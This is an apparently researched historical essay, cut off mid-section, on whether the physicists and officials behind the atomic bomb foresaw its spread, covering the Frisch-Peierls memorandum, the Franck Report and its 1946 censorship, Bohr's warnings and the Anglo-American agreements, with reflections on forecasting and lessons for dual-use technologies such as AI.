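# Did the makers of the atomic bomb foresee its spread? The record, and its lessons for dual-use technologies and AI

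## What spread, when, and what counts as having foreseen it

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the ability to make them, to more states or groups. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan the following month. No other country had one until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own and ended what historians call the atomic monopoly. Britain followed in 1952. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and a tenth, South Africa, built a few and took them apart.

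Between 1933 and the 1950s, the physicists and officials who turned nuclear fission into a weapon left letters, memoranda and predictions about who would get the bomb next. People still argue over that record, partly because they want to learn from it about other dual-use technologies, which serve both civil and harmful purposes. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), by the philosopher Toby Ord, treats the bomb as a reference case for artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, since its makers knew from the start how much it would matter and all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. Ord also warns that the next such technology may develop quite differently. To judge what the bomb's makers foresaw, it helps to know what there was to foresee, starting with the physics.

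### Fission and the two bomb materials

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus after a neutron strikes it. The split releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split other nuclei and so start a chain reaction. In a power reactor, the operators hold the reaction steady, so that each fission causes on average one more, and use the heat to make electricity. In a bomb, each fission causes more than one, and the number of splitting nuclei multiplies until the material blows itself apart.

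Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in Britain, thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, when nobody yet knew of a nucleus that would sustain one. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938. Ord recounts that once the news became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. From that spring on, any competent physicist who read the journals had access to the basic idea.

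A bomb also needs fissile material, which means uranium-235 or plutonium in a form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction. Raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, is laborious because the two kinds of uranium are chemically identical and differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent, so a plant has to repeat the separation many times. By Ord's account, enrichment took about 60 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. One method, gaseous diffusion, took 27 per cent of the budget, and nearly nine-tenths of that went on building the plant before it had produced anything.

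Plutonium avoids this problem. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and because it is a different element, chemists can separate it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Ord estimates that the American uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. But the plutonium bomb was much harder to design, and the Americans pursued both routes at once because they wanted a weapon before the war ended.

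The Manhattan Project at its peak employed about one American in a thousand. The US government spent about $1.8 billion in the project's last three years, compared with $15 million in the three years before. Uranium ore was a bottleneck for some countries, but low-grade ore is so common that nobody could have kept it from a determined state permanently. To predict when a rival would have a bomb, a forecaster in 1945 therefore had mainly to judge how fast that rival could build very large factories and how badly its leaders wanted to.

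The cost also fell. During the war, American, British and Soviet engineers tried to separate uranium isotopes in fast-spinning centrifuges and gave up. Afterwards, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work with fairly minor innovations, and the machines were about fifty times more efficient than the other methods. Anyone who judged the long-term barrier by the size of the wartime American plants would have overestimated it.

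### Why the same plants serve power and weapons

Enrichment is hard to police because a plant that makes reactor fuel already does most of the work of making bomb material. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5 per cent uranium-235, and to reach that level a plant must remove about 860 of the other atoms. To reach the 90 per cent that weapon designers prefer, it need remove only about 132 more. Real plants leave some uranium-235 in the waste, so the true figures differ, but reaching 5 per cent is still most of the work.

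Civil plants are also far bigger than a weapons programme requires. The Netherlands has no bomb, but its commercial enrichment plant at Almelo, which makes reactor fuel, has more than a hundred times the capacity of Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta. These figures come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), the survey in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

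Reactors raise the same difficulty, since every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel makes plutonium. The panel notes that even the plutonium in typical used power-reactor fuel can be used in weapons. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, with 8.6 tonnes in Japan and the rest in France and Britain. *Trump's war with Iran may be ushering in a new nuclear age*, a March 2026 Bloomberg report by Martin, Tirone and Doyle, gives 8 kilograms as enough for one weapon. On that figure, the stock inside Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs, but Japan has built none.

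The panel concludes that every state with a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to make material for weapons. Having the plant and skills to make a bomb without having made one is called nuclear latency. It is a matter of degree, and Martin and colleagues count more than twenty unarmed countries with the energy programmes, industry and engineers to start working towards a bomb. Capability is thus separate from intent, and physicists of the 1940s knew much more about capability than about intent.

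### Which states got the bomb

Kristensen and Korda give the years of the first tests and estimate the number of warheads, including retired ones that await dismantling.

| State | First nuclear test | Years after 1945 | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 0 | 5,042 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 29 August 1949 | 4 | 5,420 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 370 |
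| China | 1964 | 19 | 620 |
| Israel | None declared | – | 90 |
| India | 1974 | 29 | 190 |
| South Africa | None declared; built weapons, then dismantled them | – | 0 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 53 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 61 | 60 |
| **Total** | | | **12,187** |

The first five states got the bomb within nineteen years. The other five took four decades more, and no state has joined the list since 2006. The lead time, the interval between the first developer's success and the second's, was four years and six weeks.

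Those dates are less certain than they look. Israel has never announced a test or an arsenal, though an essay on the history site Bunk says it crossed the nuclear threshold in 1967. India exploded a device in 1974 and described it as peaceful, but Martin and colleagues say it acquired nuclear weapons in the 1990s. The date for India therefore shifts by two decades depending on whether a single explosion counts. Most lists leave out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up.

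Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, dates each country's nuclear weapons activity, explains his reasons for each date, and notes where other scholars would date it differently. He counts thirty-one countries that at least explored a weapons programme, sixteen that launched one, and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. So about two-thirds of the governments that explored getting the bomb never acquired one. A forecaster who correctly predicted in 1945 that many states would be interested could still have been very wrong about how many would succeed.

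Part of the reason may be two institutions created after the first predictions. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had tested before 1967. Every other member agrees to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs the safeguards, which are inspections and accounting meant to detect any diversion of civil material to weapons. The treaty was weak at first. The Bunk essay lists France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the states that initially stayed out, several of them with active weapons programmes. Mariana Budjeryn wrote in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar* (2016) that the treaty by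 then had 190 members and few known breaches.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is now under strain. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the members' conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, after earlier conferences had failed in 2015 and 2022. The IAEA reported in May 2025 that Iran held 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites that June and again in early 2026, and by March 2026 the material was outside safeguards. In November, members of the Iranian parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). The number of nuclear states may still grow, so the old forecasts of that number can be judged only as of 2026.

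### Five questions in place of one

Someone who asks whether the makers of the bomb foresaw its spread is asking several things at once:

1. Whether other states would get the bomb at all.
2. When they would get it, and above all when the Soviet Union would.
3. How many states would have it in the end.
4. By what route they would get there: their own research, espionage, or a civil nuclear industry turned to military use.
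5. With what consequences, such as an arms race, a war, or a wary peace.

A person could be right on one of these and badly wrong on another. A general who accepted in 1945 that the Soviet Union would build a bomb, but expected it to take twenty years, would have answered "whether" correctly and still drawn the wrong policy from it, because a government can wait on diplomacy if it has twenty years but not if it has four.

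The questions also call for different kinds of knowledge. Physics did much to settle whether the bomb would spread, because a chain reaction that works in New Mexico also works in Kazakhstan, and a successful test shows every other government that a bomb can be built. When the Soviet Union would get one depended on its factories, ore and spies, about which most American physicists knew little. How many countries get the bomb depends on the decisions of dozens of governments over decades, including some that did not exist in 1945. A physicist therefore deserves more credit for correctly predicting the number of countries than for predicting that the bomb would spread, and less blame for getting the number wrong.

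The questions also differ in how easily their answers can be checked. A scored forecast is a dated prediction specific enough to compare with what happened. Officials needed to know which year to plan for, so there are many such forecasts of the Soviet bomb. Predictions of the number of nuclear states are looser, since few forecasters defined "nuclear state". Statements about consequences are the hardest to check. Many were conditional, such as "unless there is international control, there will be an arms race", and can be tested only where the condition held. Martin and colleagues mention that India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, exchanged airstrikes in 2025. An optimist about deterrence and a pessimist could each cite that episode as support.

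### How hindsight and selection mislead

Outcomes seem obvious once we know them, and the discovery of fission shows how strong this effect is. Fermi's team began splitting uranium nuclei in 1934 but believed it was making new, heavier elements. Ord remarks that the true explanation was simple and looks obvious in retrospect, yet the world's physicists and chemists missed it for four years. Similarly, North Korea was poor, under personal rule and exposed to preventive attack, and according to *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018), most theories of proliferation gave it little chance of getting the bomb. A historian writing today can easily list reasons why it was bound to succeed. The fair test of forecasters is what they wrote before the event, with the information they had then, so memoirs written after August 1949 are weak evidence of what their writers expected in 1945.

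Selection bias is a less obvious problem. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that uranium nuclei might be breaking into large pieces. She offered no proof, and the paper had little influence. Historians remember it because she was right, and they have little reason to collect the conjectures of 1934 that proved wrong. Warnings about the bomb have been selected in the same way. Histories of the period will cite a memorandum that predicted the Soviet test to within a year, but may omit one that predicted it for 1965. A few accurate quotations can show that foresight was possible, but showing that it was common would require knowing how many other people made predictions and how accurate those predictions were.

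The wording of a forecast matters as much as whether it survived. "Other nations will in time possess this weapon" could hardly have turned out false, because it names no nation, date or test of possession. It correctly answers whether the bomb would spread, but not which nations would get it or when. Readers can also make a vague forecast seem more precise than it was, as when someone who knows the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949 takes "in a few years" to mean four. Even a dated forecast can be ambiguous. India exploded a device in 1974 but by some definitions still had no weapon, so two forecasters with the same expectation could have written down different years.

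The hardest complication is that a warning can change the outcome it predicts. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) makes this argument about civil reactors. A power programme gives a country plutonium and know-how, but it also makes a parallel weapons effort easier for outsiders to detect and makes sanctions more damaging, because the country then has an energy industry to lose. Those obstacles exist largely because people had worried since 1945 that reactors would lead to bombs and made policy accordingly. The fear would then be at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy". Predictions can also encourage spread. Martin and colleagues describe governments from Europe to East Asia debating a bomb of their own more openly than before, in the belief that countries without one are exposed, and each new prediction of spread gives other countries another reason to consider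 it.

This makes a failed forecast hard to interpret. Many people in the early 1960s expected far more nuclear states than there are now. Either they overestimated the demand for bombs or governments acted on their warnings. Budjeryn raises the same problem about the treaty when she asks whether it caused restraint or merely recorded decisions that states had made for other reasons. If it did cause restraint, the forecasters deserve some credit for helping to prevent the spread they predicted. Deciding between these explanations takes evidence about why particular governments stopped.

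## What physicists wrote about the spread of the bomb, 1933 to 1946

### A novel and a secret patent

The idea that many countries would have atomic bombs appeared in fiction before physicists wrote about it. H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free* in 1914. In the novel, scientists learn to release atomic energy in 1933, engineers build it into ordinary engines in the 1950s, and soon afterwards two alliances, both with atomic bombs, destroy each other's capitals. The survivors form a world government, which a Balkan king with a few hidden bombs then tries to overthrow. Wells answered most of the five questions: many states would have the bomb, they would reach it through civil power, and a ruinous war would follow. His dates had no basis, and a novel should not count as a forecast, but the book matters here because Leo Szilard read it in 1932.

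In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was judging the methods of the time, and he was right about them, because experimenters who fired particles at nuclei mostly missed and spent far more energy than they released. Szilard recalled many years later that a newspaper report of the speech had annoyed him into looking for a reaction that would sustain itself. The story rests on his memory, but papers from the following spring confirm its substance. In March 1934 he applied for a British patent on a neutron chain reaction, and in a later version he described a critical size beyond which the material would explode. Also that March, he sent some pages of Wells to the industrialist Hugo Hirst, remarking that the writers might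 prove better forecasters than the scientists.

Szilard did not discuss in the patent who else might build such a thing. But in 1936 he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and Ord attributes his caution to the idea's military uses. Someone who hides an invention for that reason expects others to want it, so his secrecy is early evidence that he foresaw the bomb's spread. It did not confine the idea to Britain, because the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had independently thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1934 and mentioned it to the German-born physicist Rudolf Peierls.

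### From fission to a usable bomb, 1939 to 1941

In April 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris ignored Szilard's pleas for silence and reported in *Nature* that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Ord notes that on 29 April the *New York Times* discussed large fission explosions and German officials held a secret meeting on fission. From then on, physicists disagreed mainly about whether anyone could build a bomb in practice.

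The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was practical. Early in 1939 he worked out that slow neutrons split the rare uranium-235 but hardly ever the common uranium-238. A bomb would therefore need separated uranium-235, and he said that year that existing techniques could not produce enough. The physicist Edward Teller later recalled him saying that it would mean turning the whole United States into a factory. Teller may have remembered the phrase as sharper than it was. Bohr was roughly right about the size of the job but underestimated how much a government at war would be willing to spend on it.

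In March 1940 two refugees at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need about 600 grams of pure uranium-235 if fast neutrons carried the chain reaction. The figure was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but it made the bomb look like something a country could build during the war. In a memorandum to the British government, they wrote that they knew of nobody else who had had the idea, but that Germany might well be working on it because all the theoretical data were in print. They argued that no shelter would protect people on a large scale and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. Because separating the uranium would take several months even if all went well, they urged Britain to start at once, whether or not it ever meant to use the weapon.

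No earlier document discusses the spread of the bomb as clearly as the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. Frisch and Peierls held that another state could get the bomb, that it would do so through its own research using published physics, and that the sensible response was what later writers called deterrence. They greatly underestimated how long the work would take, and they did not consider how many states might eventually build a bomb.

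American physicists read the same journals but overlooked the small bomb. Szilard (1944) blamed security rules in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, his notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. From the autumn of 1940, the rules stopped him and Enrico Fermi from talking freely with Harold Urey, who was working on isotope separation at the same university. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements but did not realise that separated uranium-235 would make a bomb of small weight. Szilard believed the American government might never have found out if the British had not told it in mid-1941. He wrote the notes to attack the security rules, so he had a motive to blame them, but he was also admitting his own oversight. Ord likewise finds that the Americans failed to consider fast neutrons for two years. He adds that the Soviet team worked out the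 need for them and that the Germans, on the available evidence, did not. The published physics was open to all four countries, and British and Soviet physicists drew the conclusion unaided.

In 1940 and 1941 these physicists feared that an enemy would get the bomb first, which is a different matter from its later spread. In May 1941 Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* warned the American government against letting an enemy nation be the first to put fission to military use, though his committee thought that probably no one could do so within two years. Szilard, who had understood earlier than anyone that a rival could build the bomb, still feared in February 1944 that an enemy would be first. He wrote that the United States had presumably lost its early lead, and that the Germans might already have made large quantities of uranium-235 by a far better method. He was badly wrong about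 how close Germany was, as it had no such method and no industrial bomb programme.

### Bohr's warning and the Chicago "Prospectus", 1944

By 1944 some physicists were writing about what would happen after the war. Bohr had escaped from Denmark the previous year, and when he saw the American project he stopped doubting that a bomb was practical. In a memorandum for President Roosevelt in July 1944 he argued that any American advantage would be temporary, and that without an agreement on control the bomb would become a permanent danger to every country, including the first to own it. He wanted to approach the Soviet Union before the weapon was ready, while an offer could still create trust. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the programme, he was convinced that the Soviet Union would do everything it could to catch up. Bohr therefore predicted that the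 bomb would spread, which country would get it next, and what would result, but he gave no date or number of states. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected his proposal in September, in a note that Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) reproduces.

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where the Manhattan Project designed its reactors, also considered the future in a "Prospectus on Nucleonics". Historians call it the Jeffries report after the committee's chairman, the metallurgist Zay Jeffries. *Nucleonics* (Eilbert 2025), a master's thesis based on the University of Chicago's archives, shows that Jeffries proposed the study on 13 July 1944 in a letter to Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, and that the committee submitted the finished report on 18 November. Atomic Archive's date of July 1944 for the report is therefore too early.

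"Nucleonics" was the committee's word for all of nuclear science and industry, by analogy with electronics. Its members wrote mostly about the benefits they expected, including power reactors, medicine and new research laboratories. But in his July letter Jeffries had said that nobody could stop the world's scientists from working "feverishly" on the subject after the war. Miles Leverett, a chemical engineer who contributed to the study, thought American industry should build up its capacity in peacetime to guarantee future military supremacy. The theoretical physicist Lothar Nordheim argued that governments should leave basic physical laws uncensored, but could and should keep plant procedures and production figures secret. The report also called for an international organisation to prevent nuclear conflict.

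The Chicago committee was emphatic that other countries would enter the field, and it expected them to do so through ordinary science. It said much less about when they would have bombs. The report is known as a warning partly because of later editing. Eilbert points out that the historian Alice Kimball Smith reprinted only part of it in her 1965 book on the scientists' movement, leaving out the first three of its seven sections, which covered the history and state of nuclear research in the United States.

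### The Franck Report, June 1945

The fullest statement came on 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test. A committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory, under the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote to the Secretary of War to argue against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on control. The chemist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the report, and Szilard was a member of the committee. The committee's case depended on a claim about spread, so *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) explained why the United States could not keep its lead and considered three ways it might try.

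The first was secrecy. British scientists already knew as much as the Americans about the basic wartime discoveries, except for particular engineering processes. The French would soon catch up, at least on the basic science. Soviet physicists had understood the essentials in 1940 and had enough experience to repeat the American work "within a few years", however hard the Americans tried to hide it. Peace would make secrecy harder still, because the project's scientists would scatter to universities and continue closely related work.

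The committee also doubted that controlling ore would preserve an American monopoly. Most known large deposits of uranium were in countries friendly to the United States, but Czechoslovakia's were not, and the Soviet Union was already mining radium, which occurs in uranium ore. The committee did not know how much uranium the Soviet Union had. It argued that a country with a fifth of the world's land was very unlikely to have none worth mining, and that nobody should base national security on that hope. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, disagreed. According to *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), Groves thought control of ore more important to an American monopoly than secrecy, and he tried covertly to buy up the world's thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. Ord cites Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, who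 estimated that captured German uranium brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. The shortage of ore delayed the Soviet Union but did not stop it, as the committee had expected.

Industrial superiority was the strongest of the three. Franck and colleagues accepted that American factories could make more and better bombs than anyone else. They denied that this would make the country safe, because a weaker enemy with enough bombs to destroy the main cities might strike first for fear of being outnumbered. Unlike the two earlier arguments, this one is about the consequences of spread. It assumes that a rival would get the bomb, which the earlier arguments have to establish.

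The committee also estimated that, after the first demonstration of the bomb, other nations might need "three or four years" to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even if the United States kept working hard. The shorter estimate was close to the time the Americans had taken, which the committee put at roughly three years under wartime pressure. Three to four years from Hiroshima is August 1948 to August 1949, and the first Soviet test came at the end of August 1949. The four-year figure was therefore almost exactly right if "overcome our present head start" meant building a first bomb, though the wording allows other readings. The longer estimate was less accurate. By 1955, on the usual estimates, the United States had more than 2,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 200, though the Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb that November, only three years after the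 Americans.

The committee did not say how many countries would get the bomb. It mentioned Britain, France and the Soviet Union as capable of building one, and China only as a country large enough to survive an attack. It considered only the possibility that scientists elsewhere would repeat the work themselves. It even suggested that a delay in revealing the bomb would leave other governments unsure whether it worked, although Soviet agents were already reporting on the project.

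### Where the committee went wrong

Several of the report's other expectations did not hold. The committee warned that an enemy could place "infernal machines" in all the big American cities in advance and explode them together, but no government is known to have hidden an atomic bomb in a rival's city. The committee also believed that retaliation would be difficult because aircraft would have to carry the bombs over long distances to a dispersed enemy. Long-range missiles and missile submarines later removed that difficulty, so a government that strikes first must now expect retaliation.

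The committee proposed scattering the country's industry and people so thinly that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. It acknowledged that this was drastic, but described it as the only apparent protection if countries failed to reach an agreement. It based its calculation on an American land area of about six million square miles, but the true figure is under four million even with Alaska. No American government tried anything on that scale. Hydrogen bombs soon made the idea hopeless. In 1954 a single American test at Bikini spread dangerous fallout over several thousand square miles.

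That test also points to an error in the opposite direction. Franck and colleagues thought that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT, but the bomb tested in New Mexico five weeks later was already about that powerful. Chicago worked on reactors and plutonium while Los Alamos designed the bomb, so the committee was probably guessing about work its members could not see.

The committee's most interesting mistake was its belief that nuclear industry was about to enter a "second stage", in which reactors would make more bomb material out of thorium or ordinary uranium than they burned. A small starting stock could then convert a large amount of cheap metal into bomb material. The committee expected this method to need no elaborate effort and to give the United States a substantial stockpile in five or six years. The United States had about 300 bombs by 1950, but it made them with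 the kind of plants that the committee had called expensive and laborious. Reactors that make more fuel than they burn have remained costly and rare, and no country has built its arsenal on thorium.

If the second stage had arrived on time, the bomb would probably have spread much further. The committee even wrote of a time when uranium and thorium would no longer be the only raw materials for bombs. Nine months later, a group of American experts and officials rejected that prospect in their plan for international control, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (reproduced by Atomic Archive). They wrote that uranium was indispensable and that nobody could reasonably expect to get atomic energy from common materials such as clay or iron. Their plan depended on this, because inspectors could watch uranium mines but could hardly watch every source of clay.

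The Franck committee's ideas for control were more modest. One was to ration uranium ore, with resident agents at the mines, though this would have ruled out nuclear power. Another was to let countries produce as much as they liked but account for every pound. A third was to dilute fissile material with other isotopes so that it could run a power plant but not a bomb. The committee assumed that a country would need two or three years to develop a way of purifying it again. Dilution works for uranium-235, as in ordinary reactor fuel, but a country that already has an enrichment plant can reverse it much faster than the committee supposed.

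### What the army censors changed

Most people who have read the Franck Report have read an altered version. In January 1946, during the campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the report. The officer who forwarded the request, whom Wellerstein quotes, understood its purpose as showing that the scientists had discussed these problems before the bombs fell. The army agreed on condition of eight changes, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch had helped to found, printed the altered text that May.

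Some changes were technical. The committee had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket, and the censors changed this to a thousand, probably because a million hinted at the hydrogen bomb. They also removed references to thorium. Wellerstein can see no technical purpose in other cuts, which removed statements that the manner of revealing the weapon might be fateful and that using it on Japan could destroy the chance of an agreement. The censors obliterated one sentence so thoroughly in every copy that Wellerstein could read it only in 2014, when he found the original in the US National Archives. In it, the committee expressed the fear that unannounced use would make other nations see the United States as a "nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

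The whole passage on the second stage is also missing from the 1946 printing, although the army's list mentions only the word "thorium", and Wellerstein does not know who cut the rest. The cut removed the committee's worst technical forecast and left its best, so the committee looked more accurate to readers of the *Bulletin* than it had been. Altered versions have stayed in circulation. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes the report as calling the bomb a "thousand" times more destructive. *The Franck Report* (2017), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says a bomb of under a ton would destroy ten square miles, where the original gives five. The opening pages of the Federation of American Scientists' *The "Franck Report"* also differ from the original.

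### The physicists who were surprised

On 6 August 1945, British intelligence was holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recording their conversations with hidden microphones. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German uranium programme, at first refused to believe that the weapon was a uranium bomb. Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, told his colleagues they were second-raters. The transcripts are unusually good evidence because the speakers did not think anyone was listening and had no time to prepare a story.

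The news surprised the Germans even though they knew a bomb was possible in principle. Heisenberg had told the German army in 1939 that enriched uranium would make an explosive of unprecedented power, but he had misjudged how much of it a bomb needed and whether any country could make that much during the war. The Germans then reasoned about spread as quickly as the Chicago committee had. That same evening one of them predicted that the peace would last only until the Russians had the bomb too. The Russians did get the bomb, but the war he predicted has not happened so far.

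Rutherford in 1933, Bohr in 1939 and Heisenberg in August 1945 all doubted that anybody would make such a weapon soon. They were not discussing whether a second country could follow the first, and a working bomb removed their reason for doubt. Their views are therefore weak evidence against the Franck committee. Better evidence would come from people who accepted that the bomb was possible and expected the American monopoly to last for decades. These people gave estimates in years, as did those who disagreed with them, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz in 1946.

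James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron and helped to lead the British bomb work, told an interviewer in 1969 that he had realised in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "inevitable". He remembered thinking that other people would soon have the same ideas and that some country would act on them. He added that he had started taking sleeping pills. He may have remembered correctly, and Frisch and Peierls had reasoned in much the same way a year earlier. But five countries had tested bombs by the time he spoke, which may have influenced his memory. The interview supports what his colleagues wrote in 1940, but would be weak evidence on its own.

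### How many physicists thought this way

The papers are good evidence that a physicist could predict the spread of the bomb from what was known at the time. Frisch and Peierls did it in 1940 from published data, and the Franck committee did it in 1945 with a fairly accurate date. But many of the physicists who wrote these papers were refugees from Hitler's Europe, with personal reasons to think about what a hostile government might do with physics, so they were not a random sample of their profession. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945; Atomic Archive), the US government's official history, the physicist Henry Smyth traced the early American effort largely to a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard, whose memorandum seems to have been the basis for discussion at the government's first meeting on uranium. The later papers came mostly from Chicago, where the main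 work had slowed by the spring of 1945 and people had time to think about the future while Los Alamos was still racing to finish the bomb.

Chicago may also be prominent partly because of what archivists and historians kept. Eilbert describes how Smith, who had lived at Los Alamos and later edited the *Bulletin*, left notes in Franck's papers identifying who had written what. Archivists at the university give most attention to the collections that researchers ask for, which makes those collections easier to use and leads more researchers to ask for them. Eilbert does not suggest that anyone set out to distort the record, but a physicist at another site who expected a twenty-year monopoly and said so only in conversation would have left no such archive.

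The number of scientists who signed documents or joined campaigns does not show how many foresaw the bomb's spread. Seven people signed the Franck Report. Szilard's petition to the president in July 1945 collected 69 signatures in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. But the petition was about using the bomb on Japan, and a signatory could have held any view about Soviet progress. Eilbert reports that about 90 per cent of the Chicago scientists joined the campaigning group Atomic Scientists of Chicago, but they did so after the war, when the world knew that the bomb worked.

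Vaynman writes that "some of the bomb's creators" clearly foresaw today's proliferation challenges. Vaynman is right to say "some", but "today's" claims too much, because the Franck committee was thinking of an arms race between great powers and wrote nothing about small states building enrichment plants under a treaty. A survey from 1945 would show how common it was to expect the bomb to spread, and one poll came close. That July the chemist Farrington Daniels asked 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory how the United States should use the bomb against Japan, but he did not ask when they thought another country would have one.

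## What officials knew and did, 1941 to 1945

Presidents Roosevelt and Truman and a handful of advisers, rather than the physicists, could decide what the United States would do about other countries' bombs. Their papers show how much of the physicists' reasoning had reached them.

### A small circle and a bargain with Britain

Vannevar Bush raised the matter with Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed. He told Roosevelt how far British and American research had got, and the two men discussed "after-war control" at some length, according to the Department of Energy's online history *First Steps Toward International Control*. Neither followed it up. The next March, Bush (1942) wrote to Roosevelt that only a small group was considering general policy and international relations. Its members were Bush, Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General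 George Marshall and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard.

It is hard to establish what Roosevelt expected. Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, finds big gaps in the evidence of the president's views between 1939 and 1941. Alexander Sachs, the economist who first raised the subject with Roosevelt in 1939, recalled him agreeing that the aim was to stop the Nazis from blowing Americans up. That concern was about an enemy bomb during the war, and it doesn't show what he thought would happen afterwards.

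Churchill was already thinking beyond the war when he told Bush that unless the Americans and British worked together, Germany or Russia might win the race for a weapon it could use for "international blackmail". The Americans had cut the exchange of information with Britain to a minimum in 1942, and he wanted it restored. That gave him a motive for raising the danger, but he had still named the Soviet Union as a possible owner of the bomb some two years before anyone had one.

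Churchill and Roosevelt settled the quarrel at Quebec in August 1943. Groves (1945) summarised the terms in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each would need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to give anyone else information about it. Britain gave up any commercial claims beyond what the American president thought fair, and a joint committee would oversee the exchange of information. The consent rule was applied on 4 July 1945, when the British told the Combined Policy Committee (1945) that they agreed to the bomb's use against Japan. The rule on information meant that an American president would need Churchill's agreement before telling Stalin about the project.

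The two governments also tried to control the supply of uranium ore. In June 1944 they created a joint trust with $25 million to buy it, and that September they signed an agreement with Belgium that gave them some control over ore from the Belgian Congo for ten years. Groves listed the Congo, northern Canada and Colorado as the only known deposits of any size, with the Congo's by far the richest. Part of the motive was to spare American ore, but he also wrote of a policy of controlling uranium throughout the world. That policy suggests officials thought a rival might be able to build a bomb.

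Later in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short private note, usually called the Hyde Park aide-mémoire. They rejected the suggestion that the world should be told about the bomb in order to seek an international agreement, and they kept the subject in the "utmost secrecy". According to Atomic Archive's copy of the text, the two countries' full military and commercial collaboration was to continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it. Roosevelt and Churchill also ordered enquiries into the activities of Niels Bohr, whose proposal they had just turned down.

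### The Bush-Conant memorandum, September 1944

Roosevelt showed the Hyde Park note to none of his advisers, so Bush had to infer the policy from a conversation. On 22 September the president called him to the White House without telling him the subject. Admiral Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, were also there. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) described Roosevelt as mainly worried about security: how much Bohr knew, whether he could be trusted, and how the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter had learned of the project.

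Bush, one of the best-informed officials in Washington, received a distorted version of Bohr's argument, the most important warning of 1944. He wrote that he believed Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb at once, threaten Germany with it, and keep the peace after the war through British and American control. Bohr wanted nearly the opposite, an agreement that included the Soviet Union.

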